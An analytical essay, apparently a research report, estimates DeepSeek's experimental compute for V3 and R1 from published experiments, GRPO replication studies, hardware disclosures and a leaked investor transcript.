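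One reason may be that the advantage formula lets GRPO learn only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6 percent of 16-answer groups will contain a right answer, so nearly all the compute spent on that problem is wasted. If the model solves it once in ten attempts, 81 percent of groups will contain one. V3's base model solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems before any reinforcement learning.

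Despite the failure of the other 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek had some success with Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model of the same size specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The most likely explanation is that specialised pre-training can partly make up for small size, as it did in DeepSeekMath.

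Once a strong reasoning model exists, smaller ones can learn from it at low cost. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, most of them reasoning written by an earlier stage of R1. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so three passes through them took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost about $4,000 at V3's training speed. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024. The long reinforcement learning run on the same base model, without R1's examples, reached only 47.0 percent.

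Some replications that used little compute are therefore less impressive than they look. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four A40 GPUs within 24 hours, which is at most 96 GPU-hours. But DeepSeek had already fine-tuned that model on R1's examples. The experiment shows that more reinforcement learning can take little compute for a model like this, but it isn't much evidence of how much compute it takes to produce a reasoning model from scratch.

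### Corrections to the formula

A more independent replication started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports that plain GRPO reached only 30 percent on AIME 2024, far below DeepSeek's 47 percent. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details. They added several changes, one after another:

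| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + let unlikely tokens gain more probability | 38 |
| + penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47 |

The full method beat DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps. The table shows that someone who knew the published formula could still end up 17 points behind DeepSeek. It doesn't isolate each change's separate contribution, because the researchers added the changes in one particular order.

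Giving every token equal weight corrects a flaw in how GRPO takes its averages. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. GRPO averages within each answer first, so each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. A model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making the answer longer.

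Another correction, Dr. GRPO, also changes this averaging and drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives larger advantages on very easy and very hard questions than on evenly split ones, but only to the rarer kind of answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the effect without that limit. With one right answer out of four, the right one gets an advantage of 1.73, compared with 1 in an even split, but each of the three wrong ones gets only −0.58. The average size is 0.87, still below the 1 of an even split. Without the division, the averages would be 0.375 and 0.5, a proportionally wider gap.

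*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that, for large groups, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the model's success rate on a question. An improvement from 1 to 2 percent then counts about four times as much as one from 50 to 51 percent. This may not be a fault, since a reasoning model may have the most to gain on questions it rarely solves.

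Removing the division also makes the updates smaller. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the advantage shrinks by a factor of nearly three in a group of 8 and up to about ten in groups of 64 to 128. Comparing the two formulas could therefore partly measure the effect of smaller updates.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses a further bias that neither version removes. If a model solves a question 1 percent of the time, the reward for a right answer is 0.99 above the expected reward. But in a group of four, a right answer raises the group's mean reward to at least 0.25, so GRPO gives it an advantage of at most 0.75 before the division.

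Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and found that the three performed about equally well. The theoretical objection to dividing by the group's standard deviation seems sound, but the choice made little difference in practice, at least for the 8-billion-parameter model they used.

### The price of learning how it scales

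Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta or American universities, wanted to know which reinforcement learning methods keep improving with more compute. They fitted each training run with the curve

score = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

where C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting score, L the ceiling that the score approaches, M the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. Two methods can have similar scores early on and very different ceilings.

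The ScaleRL study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, which are much faster than H800s. The researchers first tested individual changes for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, stopping there because some versions became unstable in longer runs. They then combined the best changes into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested removing each one in turn, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

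The effects of several choices depended on the scale of training. Small batches of questions sometimes did better early but fell behind later. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. Computing the model's final layer in 32 bits gave one of the biggest gains, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in a test with an earlier version of the recipe. The extra precision reduces rounding mismatches between programs, a problem that also arose with MXFP8.

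A stronger base model also helped. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to study the narrower problem of how to divide compute between more questions and more answers per question. It recommends more questions when the budget allows only a few training steps, and more answers per question as the number of steps grows. Khatri and colleagues found that this division hardly mattered for batches of moderate size, so the advice may depend on the training setup.

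| Work | GPU-hours | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Main GRPO run in DeepSeekMath | about 650, estimated at V3's speed | H800 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | H800 |
| *IsoCompute Playbook* | about 120,000 | H200 |
| Khatri and colleagues | over 400,000 | GB200 |

Discovering GRPO took little compute by this measure, but learning to scale it took much more. Even if the DeepSeekMath run took ten times as long as estimated, R1-Zero would still have used about 15 times as many GPU-hours. However, the comparison overstates how much compute was necessary. DeepSeek built R1 before either of the large studies existed, so a developer can find a working recipe without them. Both studies also tested many choices unrelated to GRPO's formula.

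Short runs still can't replace this work entirely. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early results made the curves unreliable, and the whole DeepSeekMath run may have been shorter than that. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, a curve with a ceiling and a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, both fit the training runs well, so the data don't show how far the scores could rise.

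The early part of a longer run can be used to predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues forecast the rest of their largest run from its first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results stayed close to the forecast. For their 16,000-GPU-hour runs, the first 8,000 GPU-hours were enough. A team with a new idea can use the same method to decide halfway through a run whether to finish it, but 8,000 GPU-hours is still about twelve times the estimate for the run that introduced GRPO.

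## The published experiments added up

The main GRPO run in DeepSeekMath used about $1,300 of compute. DeepSeek's published tests of the other three innovations each used more than a hundred times as much. The table converts FLOP to GPU-hours at V3's training speed so that all four are in the same units.

| Innovation | FLOP | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
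| Multi-head latent attention | 1.56 × 10²³ | 126,000 | $253,000 | 4.7% |
| Fine-grained mixture-of-experts | 1.19 × 10²³ | 96,000 | $193,000 | 3.6% |
| FP8 training | 2.64 × 10²³ | 214,000 | $428,000 | 8.0% |
| GRPO (main run) | 0.01 × 10²³ | 650 | $1,300 | 0.02% |
| Total | 5.4 × 10²³ | 437,000 | $875,000 | 16.4% |

The cluster that trained V3 could have done all of this in nine days.

The FP8 row includes the two BF16 models that DeepSeek trained for comparison. Without them, the total falls to 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 12 percent of V3's pre-training compute and costs about $660,000.

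The dollar figures are probably a little low, because every run in the table except the two in FP8 presumably used 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower. If FP8 was 34 percent faster, as in the Swiss experiments, the total rises to about $1.1 million. The GPU-hours are also converted rather than recorded, since Dai and colleagues ran their experiments on a mixture of A100s and H800s.

The GRPO row leaves out R1-Zero because DeepSeek trained it after V3's pre-training and reports its cost separately. Adding it would raise the cost by $202,000 but the FLOP count by only about 3 percent.

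### Multi-token prediction, fill-in-the-middle and load balancing

Barnett's catalogue has two other large entries for DeepSeek's own experiments. One is multi-token prediction, whose four test runs took 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other is fill-in-the-middle, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, such as when a programmer is typing halfway down a file. The software cuts a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, and moves the middle to the back. The model then learns to write the middle by ordinary next-token prediction, using the text from both sides of the gap. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this at a rate of 50 percent to the training text of a 16-billion-parameter programming model. V3 uses a rate of 10 percent.

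Barnett gives 8.64 × 10²² FLOP for fill-in-the-middle, and the rule of six shows where the number comes from:

6 × 2.4 billion × 6 trillion = 8.64 × 10²² FLOP

That is the entire additional pre-training of the 16-billion-parameter model.

The third addition is the four later load-balancing runs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Barnett counts only the small trials that came before them.

| Experiments | FLOP | Running total | Share of V3's pre-training |
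|---|---|---|---|
| The four innovations | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10²³ | 16% |
| Multi-token prediction | 1.74 × 10²³ | 7.1 × 10²³ | 22% |
| Fill-in-the-middle | 0.86 × 10²³ | 8.0 × 10²³ | 24% |
| Load balancing | 1.86 × 10²³ | 9.9 × 10²³ | 30% |

Including Barnett's two large entries, the published experiments cost about a quarter as much as V3's pre-training, or $1.3 million. Adding load balancing raises the total to 30 percent, or $1.6 million.

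### Shared baselines and released models

Some of this compute may not have been spent on research, and some of it may be in the table twice.

Fill-in-the-middle is the clearest case. DeepSeek released the 16-billion-parameter programming model, so it would have done most of that training anyway, and fill-in-the-middle only moves pieces of text around, which adds almost no arithmetic. The run was also a weak experiment, because Zhu and colleagues didn't use fill-in-the-middle for the 236-billion-parameter version, and comparing models of such different sizes can't isolate the method's effect. If a released model's whole training counts as research, the larger model's should arguably count too. Its additional pre-training took about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as everything else in the table combined.

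The 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model, which took 3.4 × 10²² FLOP to train, was also both a test and a release. Excluding the two models removes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP from the total.

The large baselines for multi-token prediction and load balancing may be snapshots of the BF16 run from the FP8 comparison rather than separate runs. Their MMLU scores, 67.5 and 68.3, are compatible with this but don't prove it. If DeepSeek shared baselines wherever the published sizes and scores allow, the sum falls by another 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

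Both corrections together leave about 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still 22 percent of V3's pre-training compute and would cost $1.1 million at V3's speed. The MLA estimate is the least reliable part of this figure because Barnett gives a total without listing the runs.

### Experiments missing from the sum

The corrections in the other direction are harder to put numbers on, and probably much larger.

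The only clearly failed run with a published size is the FP8 model that diverged after about 300 billion tokens. It took 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half a percent of the sum. DeepSeek's ideas probably fail more often than that share suggests.

Other papers mention abandoned ideas without enough detail to count them. Zhu and colleagues ran into unstable training and sudden spikes in the gradients, blamed a technique called exponential normalisation, and went back to the conventional method. They don't say how far training had got. Every 100 billion tokens lost would have cost about $2,300 on the small model and $20,000 on the large one. (V3's own pre-training needed no restarts, according to its technical report, so at least the $5.576 million hides none.)

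The logarithmic number format that DeepSeek tried and dropped is a similar case. Zhao and colleagues compared an 8-bit version with both FP8 formats, and a 10-bit version with BF16. If each format had its own training run, they trained five models with about 7 billion parameters each, at a total cost of roughly $34,000 for every 100 billion tokens per model. They were also testing several other formats for the same purpose.

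DeepSeek also had to choose training settings. V3's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, peaks at 0.00022 and stays there until the model has trained on 10 trillion tokens. The extra objective for multi-token prediction has a weight of 0.3 at first and 0.1 later. DeepSeek's report gives these values but not the experiments behind them. The cost of searching for such values depends on the scale of the trials. Ten trials on DeepSeekMoE's 2-billion-parameter model would cost about $3,400, while ten on a 16-billion-parameter model trained for 1.33 trillion tokens would cost $310,000, more than the published MLA experiments cost.

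Data is probably a bigger gap. DeepSeek's own caveat about the $5.576 million lists data as one of the subjects of its excluded experiments, and the sum contains almost nothing on it. Some of this work is public. Zhu and colleagues tested a new collection of code on models with 1 billion parameters:

| Training data | Tokens | HumanEval | MBPP (basic programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old collection | 1 trillion | 30.5 | 44.6 |
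| New collection | 1 trillion | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| New collection | 2 trillion | 37.2 | 54.0 |

These runs took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or $29,000, if the third continued from the second. The published experiments in DeepSeekMath, most of them about data, took slightly more. DeepSeekMath also mentions, without reporting the results, trial runs on the best 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, which were used to decide how many tokens to keep. Those runs were for one subject, while V3's training data covers many subjects and languages. DeepSeek also changed the mixture after V2 to include more mathematics and programming and more languages besides English and Chinese.

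The rule of six also omits the attention arithmetic, which causes a smaller error. This arithmetic makes up a larger share of the work in the large test models than in V3, so their compute as a share of V3's pre-training is about a tenth higher than the tables show. Small models may also run less efficiently than V3 did, which would add GPU-hours and dollars but no FLOP. DeepSeek hasn't published the GPU-hours for these tests.

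### What Barnett's catalogue can't capture

Barnett chose innovations that Meta or DeepSeek had used in a finished model. This is a sensible way to find ideas that matter, but it limits the catalogue to successes. He suggests interviewing researchers to learn how much compute goes into unpublished experiments.

His entries also range from small first trials to a product's entire training, so it would be a mistake to compare them as if each showed the compute needed to develop an idea. The catalogue covers nothing after pre-training, so it leaves out GRPO, and its FP8 entries all come from organisations other than DeepSeek.

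Those other organisations did a lot of the work. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, DeepSeek developed five, with a total of 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The other 12 add up to 5.7 × 10²³. Almost all of that comes from three papers:

| Earlier work by others | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 3.85 × 10²³ |
| FP8-LM | 1.08 × 10²³ |
| Fill-in-the-middle | 0.66 × 10²³ |

All of this counts toward the compute the ideas took to develop, but not toward DeepSeek's spending, because DeepSeek didn't pay for it. The earlier multi-token prediction experiments used more than twice as much compute as DeepSeek's own. The catalogue also omits some earlier work, such as GShard, the design that DeepSeekMoE improved on.

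Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own colleagues. DeepSeek's five entries out of 17 may therefore overstate its share of the ideas in V3.

### Compute used and compute required

DeepSeek used at least as much compute as Barnett's totals, but it may have needed less, and its own tests show how large the difference could be.

The tests of FP8, multi-token prediction and load balancing together account for 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly two thirds of the sum. A developer short of chips could have skipped the large models and used one small baseline for all three methods. That would have required four runs of 1.9 × 10²² FLOP each, or an eighth of the compute those tests used. The developer would have learned less about how the methods behave in large models, but might have accepted that risk. Barnett expects researchers under such constraints to work at smaller scales, stop unpromising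 runs earlier and perhaps look for different kinds of ideas.

The compute required could also be higher than the published total, because even a developer that uses compute sparingly has to test some ideas that fail. So the total is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what was required.

The sum of the published experiments is a solid lower bound on DeepSeek's research compute. DeepSeek used at least a fifth as much compute on experiments as on V3's pre-training, and the $5.576 million includes none of it. But we can't infer the total from this sum, because it counts only the experiments DeepSeek chose to publish. If the company had tried ten times as many ideas and written up the same ones, these tables would be the same.

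## Unpublished experiments: what DeepSeek's hardware and other developers' budgets imply

DeepSeek's research compute lies somewhere between what its published experiments used and what its chips could deliver. Those limits are far apart, but what other developers spend on experiments helps narrow the range.

### A year on the chips DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. If those chips had run without a break for a year, they would have delivered

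2,048 × 8,760 hours ≈ 17.9 million GPU-hours.

V3's final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which left at most 15.2 million for everything else. That is 5.4 times what the final run used, and worth $30 million at DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour.

The choice of one year is a little arbitrary. DeepSeek published all four innovations between January and December 2024, but some of the experiments behind its mixture-of-experts design must date from 2023.

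DeepSeek could also use an older and larger cluster. According to Patel and colleagues, its parent company High-Flyer invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the US restricted chip exports to China. In a 2023 interview quoted in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋* (姚, 2026), Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said High-Flyer started with one card and had 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019 and later 10,000. He said commercial hosting no longer met the company's needs beyond a few hundred cards, so it built its own machine rooms.

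An A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of an H800's. The old cluster's 10,000 A100s therefore compute about as fast as 3,300 H800s, which is faster than the cluster that trained V3. In a year, they could do the work of 29 million H800-hours. Together, the two clusters had the equivalent of 44 million H800-hours left after V3's final run, 16 times what that run used.

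The A100s have no hardware for 8-bit floating-point (FP8) arithmetic, so DeepSeek had to measure the speed of FP8 training on H800s. But it used A100s for some of the mixture-of-experts experiments and its early work on reasoning.

### Hours that went to other work

No cluster runs experiments all year. Chips break down or sit idle between jobs, and DeepSeek also used its hardware to answer users' questions and to train other models for release.

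We can estimate the hardware for serving users from DeepSeek's own figures. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that DeepSeek put R1's average daily revenue at $562,027 in February 2025, with a profit margin of 545 percent. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, points out that the margin was theoretical, but it still reveals the cost. If profit was 5.45 times cost, revenue was 6.45 times cost:

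$562,027 / 6.45 ≈ $87,000 a day

At $2 an hour, a GPU costs $48 a day, so this would pay for about 1,800 GPUs. At that rate, serving users took as many GPU-hours every nine weeks as V3's final run did in total.

An average of 1,800 also suggests that DeepSeek had more than 2,048 H800s by then, or other chips that could do the same job. Demand varies over the day, and a peak only 13 percent above the average would have filled the whole V3 cluster and left no chips for research. The 15.2 million GPU-hours are therefore an upper limit for one cluster, and DeepSeek may have had other modern clusters.

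Far fewer people used DeepSeek in 2024, before R1 made it famous, so the table below assumes that serving took a tenth as many GPUs that year as in February 2025. The other deductions are also assumptions. The additional pre-training of V2's programming version would have taken 620,000 GPU-hours at V3's speed, and probably about a million without 8-bit arithmetic. Adding an assumed 1.5 million for V2 itself brings the total to 2.5 million. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share their GPUs, so the table allocates half of the A100s' working time to High-Flyer.

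| Use of the chips in 2024 | H800s | A100s, converted to H800-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Running all year | 17.9 million | 29.2 million |
| Idle time and repairs (20 percent) | −3.6 million | −5.8 million |
| V3's final run | −2.8 million | – |
| Final runs of V2 and its programming version | −2.5 million | – |
| Serving users | −1.6 million | – |
| High-Flyer's trading and other work | – | −11.7 million |
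| Left for experiments | 7.4 million | 11.7 million |

That leaves about 19 million H800-hours, which is seven times V3's final run and would cost $38 million. The result depends most on High-Flyer's share of the A100s, about which there is hardly any public information. If High-Flyer needed none of them, the remainder rises to 31 million hours, or 11 times the final run. If it needed all of them, only the 7.4 million hours on the H800s are left, or 2.7 times the final run.

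### 50,000 chips or 20,000?

These calculations assume that DeepSeek had only the chips it has disclosed. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry analysis firm, think it had many more. In January 2025 they estimated that it had access to about 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest must be mostly H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China after the US banned the H800. They also mention orders for many more H20s but don't make clear how many had arrived.

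The 50,000 sounds larger than it is. An H20 has a peak of 148 trillion FLOP/s, about 15 percent of an H100's, so 30,000 of them compute about as fast as 4,500 H100s. Added to the other 20,000 chips, they make about 24,500 H100-equivalents, meaning that DeepSeek's Hopper chips had the combined computing speed of that many H100s. (For serving users the H20 is better than this suggests, because it has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster.)

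Patel and colleagues put the cost of all DeepSeek's servers at $1.6 billion, or $32,000 per GPU if there are 50,000, and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. They sound surer of a much lower figure, and say they are confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. At $30,000 a chip, $500 million would buy about 17,000 H100s, with nothing left for other hardware. They don't explain how they counted the chips, but refer readers to their own model of the accelerator market.

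Liang gave a much smaller number in May 2026, in remarks at a private investor meeting that later leaked. He said DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, most of which had arrived within the previous month or two, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of his remarks by the technology desk of a Chinese news site.

The "H" presumably stands for the H100 or H800, which compute equally fast. If most of the 20,000 were new, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents until the spring of 2026. The chips it has disclosed, 2,048 H800s and 10,000 A100s, equal about 5,400 H100s. Liang's remark is therefore consistent with the disclosed chips and would allow up to 4,600 more H100-equivalents.

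### How far to trust the leaked remarks

The transcript is a 42-page document. According to 姚, speech recognition software turned a recording of 3 hours and 44 minutes into text, and an AI model then tidied the text. The document doesn't distinguish between speakers and includes a warning that some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 looked for the recording and found no public copy. Feng (2026) notes in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek has not confirmed the document's authenticity.

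There is good evidence, however, that the meeting took place. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, obtained the transcript for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily and checked it with institutions that had invested in DeepSeek. The investors confirmed that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. A few days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Liang had told prospective backers to hold off on a new funding round. He was reportedly frustrated that his remarks had become public, which also suggests that the transcript is genuine.

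Some of the numbers in the transcript agree with each other. Liang said that DeepSeek sets its prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months, and called this a sixfold profit. Elsewhere he said that Nvidia chips last about five years for accounting purposes, which is six times ten months. Beliūnas adds that a sixfold profit is close to the 545 percent margin DeepSeek had published. This second match is weaker evidence that the transcript is authentic, since a forger could have looked up the margin, but it suggests that the software transcribed these numbers correctly.

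The figure of 20,000 cards is harder to check. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek might reach several hundred million dollars of annual revenue from business customers if demand kept growing and it could buy more cards. With a payback time of ten months, $1 of hardware earns $1.20 a year, so $300 million of revenue would take $250 million of hardware, or about 8,000 cards at $30,000 each. This makes it unlikely that the software misheard a much smaller number, such as 2,000, but does little to rule out a larger one.

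The selection by 凤凰网科技 is the most useful of the available reports on this point because it keeps Liang's wording. Beliūnas's summary refers to a "20,000-GPU fleet", which omits that Liang was counting equivalents rather than physical chips. DeepSeek could own far more than 20,000 chips if many of them are slow.

### Can both figures be right?

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to 20,000 H100s and H800s in January 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Liang's figure of fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents more than a year later.

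The H20s explain little of this, because 30,000 of them add only 4,500 H100-equivalents, though some of DeepSeek's orders may never have arrived after the US restricted H20 exports in April 2025. The old A100s explain even less. High-Flyer bought them in 2021, so by Liang's five-year rule they had almost no accounting value left in 2026, and he may not have counted them. That would leave room for more Hopper chips in his total, though still fewer than 10,000.

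A better explanation is that the two figures cover different chips. Patel and colleagues count what DeepSeek had "access to", including GPUs it shared with High-Flyer, while Liang may have meant only those DeepSeek owned. At least half of the 20,000 H100s and H800s would then have to belong to High-Flyer or someone else. That is possible, but a hedge fund with that many spare chips would probably have lent more of them to DeepSeek, which has the same boss. Renting is less likely, because Liang told investors that DeepSeek had built all its clusters itself.

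Liang had reasons to understate DeepSeek's chip count. A low count makes the company look efficient, shows investors what their money is for, and could help it avoid questions about export controls. However, he was speaking in private, and according to ChinaTalk he told the same audience that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Someone trying to hide illegal purchases would be unlikely to say that. Patel and colleagues had no obvious reason to inflate their number, but they were estimating from outside the company.

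A third figure comes from *DeepSeek interview 2025 01 27* (2025), an anonymous text that dismisses the 50,000 figure and mentions 10,000 A100s and "possibly" 3,000 H800s. That would be about 6,300 H100-equivalents, which fits Liang's account well. But the text adds very little, because it cites only public information for its numbers and maintains that DeepSeek bought no noncompliant chips, which conflicts with what Liang said later.

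Liang's figure seems the better guide to what DeepSeek's researchers could use, mainly because he knew the number, unlike the outsiders. The next table shows how much the result depends on which figure is used. It assumes that all the chips ran all year and subtracts only V3's final run, so each row is an upper limit.

| Hardware in 2024 | H100-equivalents | GPU-hours left after V3's final run | Multiple of the final run |
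|---|---|---|---|
| V3's cluster | 2,048 | 15 million | 5 |
| V3's cluster and the A100s | 5,400 | 44 million | 16 |
| The most that Liang's remark allows | 10,000 | 85 million | 30 |
| Patel and colleagues' H800s and H100s | 20,000 | 172 million | 62 |

Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 employees. The 19 million H800-hours that remained after deductions would run 15 H800s per employee around the clock, a number that a research team could easily keep busy. In the last row of the table, each employee would have about 130.

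### What other developers spend on experiments

DeepSeek's hardware limits how much compute it could have used for experiments. The best evidence of how much it probably did use is the ratio of experimental compute to final-run compute at other companies.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. If so, experiments take more compute than final runs and serving users combined. The ratio of experiments to final runs must then be above one, and it is probably well above one at the biggest companies, where serving users takes a large share.

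The essay also looks at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which are more like DeepSeek. Both are Chinese and release open models, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two together. According to Epoch AI, they too spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The essay uses them to argue that copying other companies' published methods doesn't remove the need for experiments. A company that learns about a method from a paper still has to test whether it works with its own data and chips.

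Both companies are imperfect stand-ins for DeepSeek. MiniMax also develops video models, while Liang says DeepSeek avoids video because it has little to do with intelligence. The two companies' spending also dates from a later period, when reinforcement learning had become a bigger part of the work. A fast-growing company also spends part of each year's research budget on the next year's larger model, which raises the ratio.

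This pattern fits Lambert's guess that the pre-training experiments for V3 took two to four times the reported compute, or 5.6 to 11.2 million GPU-hours. The 7.4 million GPU-hours left on the H800s after deductions would cover only about the lower third of this range. Anything more would have required DeepSeek's A100s as well, or more H800s than it has disclosed.

### A paper that counts its unreported runs

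Company budgets don't show how much work goes unreported for each published experiment. Research papers hardly ever give this number either, but *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. It proposes a rule for keeping training stable in looped Transformers, which pass a text through the same layers several times instead of adding new ones.

Their main experiment compares 16 models, covering two designs at two sizes, each with one, three, five or seven passes through the layers. The smallest model took 37 GPU-hours to train and the largest 620.

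| Experiments | H200 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| The 16 models in the main comparison | about 3,700 |
| Exploratory experiments that the paper doesn't report | about 7,000 |
| Total | about 10,700 |

The unreported runs tested other training methods and more benchmarks. They used almost twice as much compute as the main comparison, so the whole project took 2.9 times as much as a reader would estimate from that comparison.

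Even this unusually open account has gaps. It doesn't separately list Li and colleagues' experiments with a model that solves visual puzzles, or a series in an appendix that varies one setting of their rule over seven values, with up to five runs per value. Each run took 90 minutes on four GPUs, so the series took up to 210 GPU-hours before repeats.

The published DeepSeek experiments used about 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP after corrections for shared baselines and released models. Multiplying by 2.9 gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.6 times the compute of V3's final run. At V3's training speed, that would take 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.3 million.

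The multiplier could be too high for DeepSeek. Almost all of its published compute went into a few large validation runs, and its unpublished runs were probably smaller on average. The models in Li and colleagues' project were all small, so an exploratory run could take nearly as much compute as a reported one.

There is a stronger reason to think the DeepLoop multiplier is too low. Li and colleagues counted the unreported work on one idea that succeeded, but a company also tries ideas that never lead to a paper. DeepSeek's employees have a lot of freedom to try such ideas. Liang told investors that assigned work should take no more than half of their time, and ChinaTalk reports that they can spend the other half on research they choose if compute is available. DeepSeek has even advertised jobs with unlimited use of its GPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. The multiplier also misses most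 of the experiments on data and training settings, because the published sum includes so few of them.

### A range for V3

The estimates so far are easiest to compare in GPU-hours, with V3's final run as the unit.

| Basis | GPU-hours | Multiple of the final run | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published experiments, after corrections | 0.6 million | 0.2 | $1.1 million |
| The same, multiplied by 2.9 | 1.7 million | 0.6 | $3.3 million |
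| Lambert's guess | 5.6 to 11.2 million | 2 to 4 | $11 to $22 million |
| Disclosed hardware, after deductions | 19 million | 7 | $38 million |
| Disclosed hardware, running all year | 44 million | 16 | $89 million |

The research compute for V3 was probably between one and seven times that of the final run, or 3 to 19 million GPU-hours ($6 million to $38 million). Three times seems a reasonable single estimate, which would be about 8 million GPU-hours and $17 million.

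A ratio below one is hard to believe given the chips DeepSeek certainly had. V3's final run took less than a sixth of what its cluster could deliver in a year. If the experiments had taken less than the final run, DeepSeek would have left more than half of the remaining H800 time unused and never needed the A100s. That doesn't fit with its chief executive's wish to buy as many cards as he can get at a reasonable price, or with the spending of MiniMax and Zhipu.

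The upper end is less certain because it depends on the guess that High-Flyer used half of the A100s' time and the assumption that DeepSeek had no other large clusters in 2024. If Patel and colleagues are right about the H100s and H800s, DeepSeek could have used several times as much compute. Counting experiments from 2023 would also raise the upper end. From May 2023, when High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek, to the end of that year, the same share of the A100s' time would add up to 8 million H800-hours, though part of that went into training DeepSeek's first models.

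The ratio is lower in FLOP because experiments usually run less efficiently than a final run. If they ran at half of V3's speed, 3 to 19 million GPU-hours would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 0.5 to 3.5 times the FLOP used in V3's pre-training.

With the experiments included, V3's compute would have cost roughly $11 million to $44 million, before salaries and data, instead of the headline $5.6 million. That is still far below the $1.6 billion that some reports gave as the true cost.

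### The share of the four innovations

Only part of this research was about multi-head latent attention, fine-grained experts, FP8 and GRPO. The published experiments on these four techniques took about 437,000 GPU-hours at V3's speed. With the DeepLoop multiplier, the total is 1.3 million GPU-hours, or $2.5 million.

A second estimate starts from DeepSeek's total research compute. The four innovations account for over half of the published compute, but their share of the total must be smaller because DeepSeek published so little of its work on data and training settings. If they took between a quarter and a half of 8 million GPU-hours, that is 2 to 4 million GPU-hours, worth $4 million to $8 million. Together, the two estimates suggest that the four innovations took between 0.5 and 1.5 times as much compute as V3's final run.

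Multi-head latent attention offers a plausibility check, since DeepSeek's team worked on it for months. If that team had a tenth of V3's cluster, or 205 H800s, for three months, it would have used 449,000 GPU-hours, worth $900,000. That is 3.6 times what the published experiments on the method used, not far from the DeepLoop multiplier. The check is rough because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips the team had.

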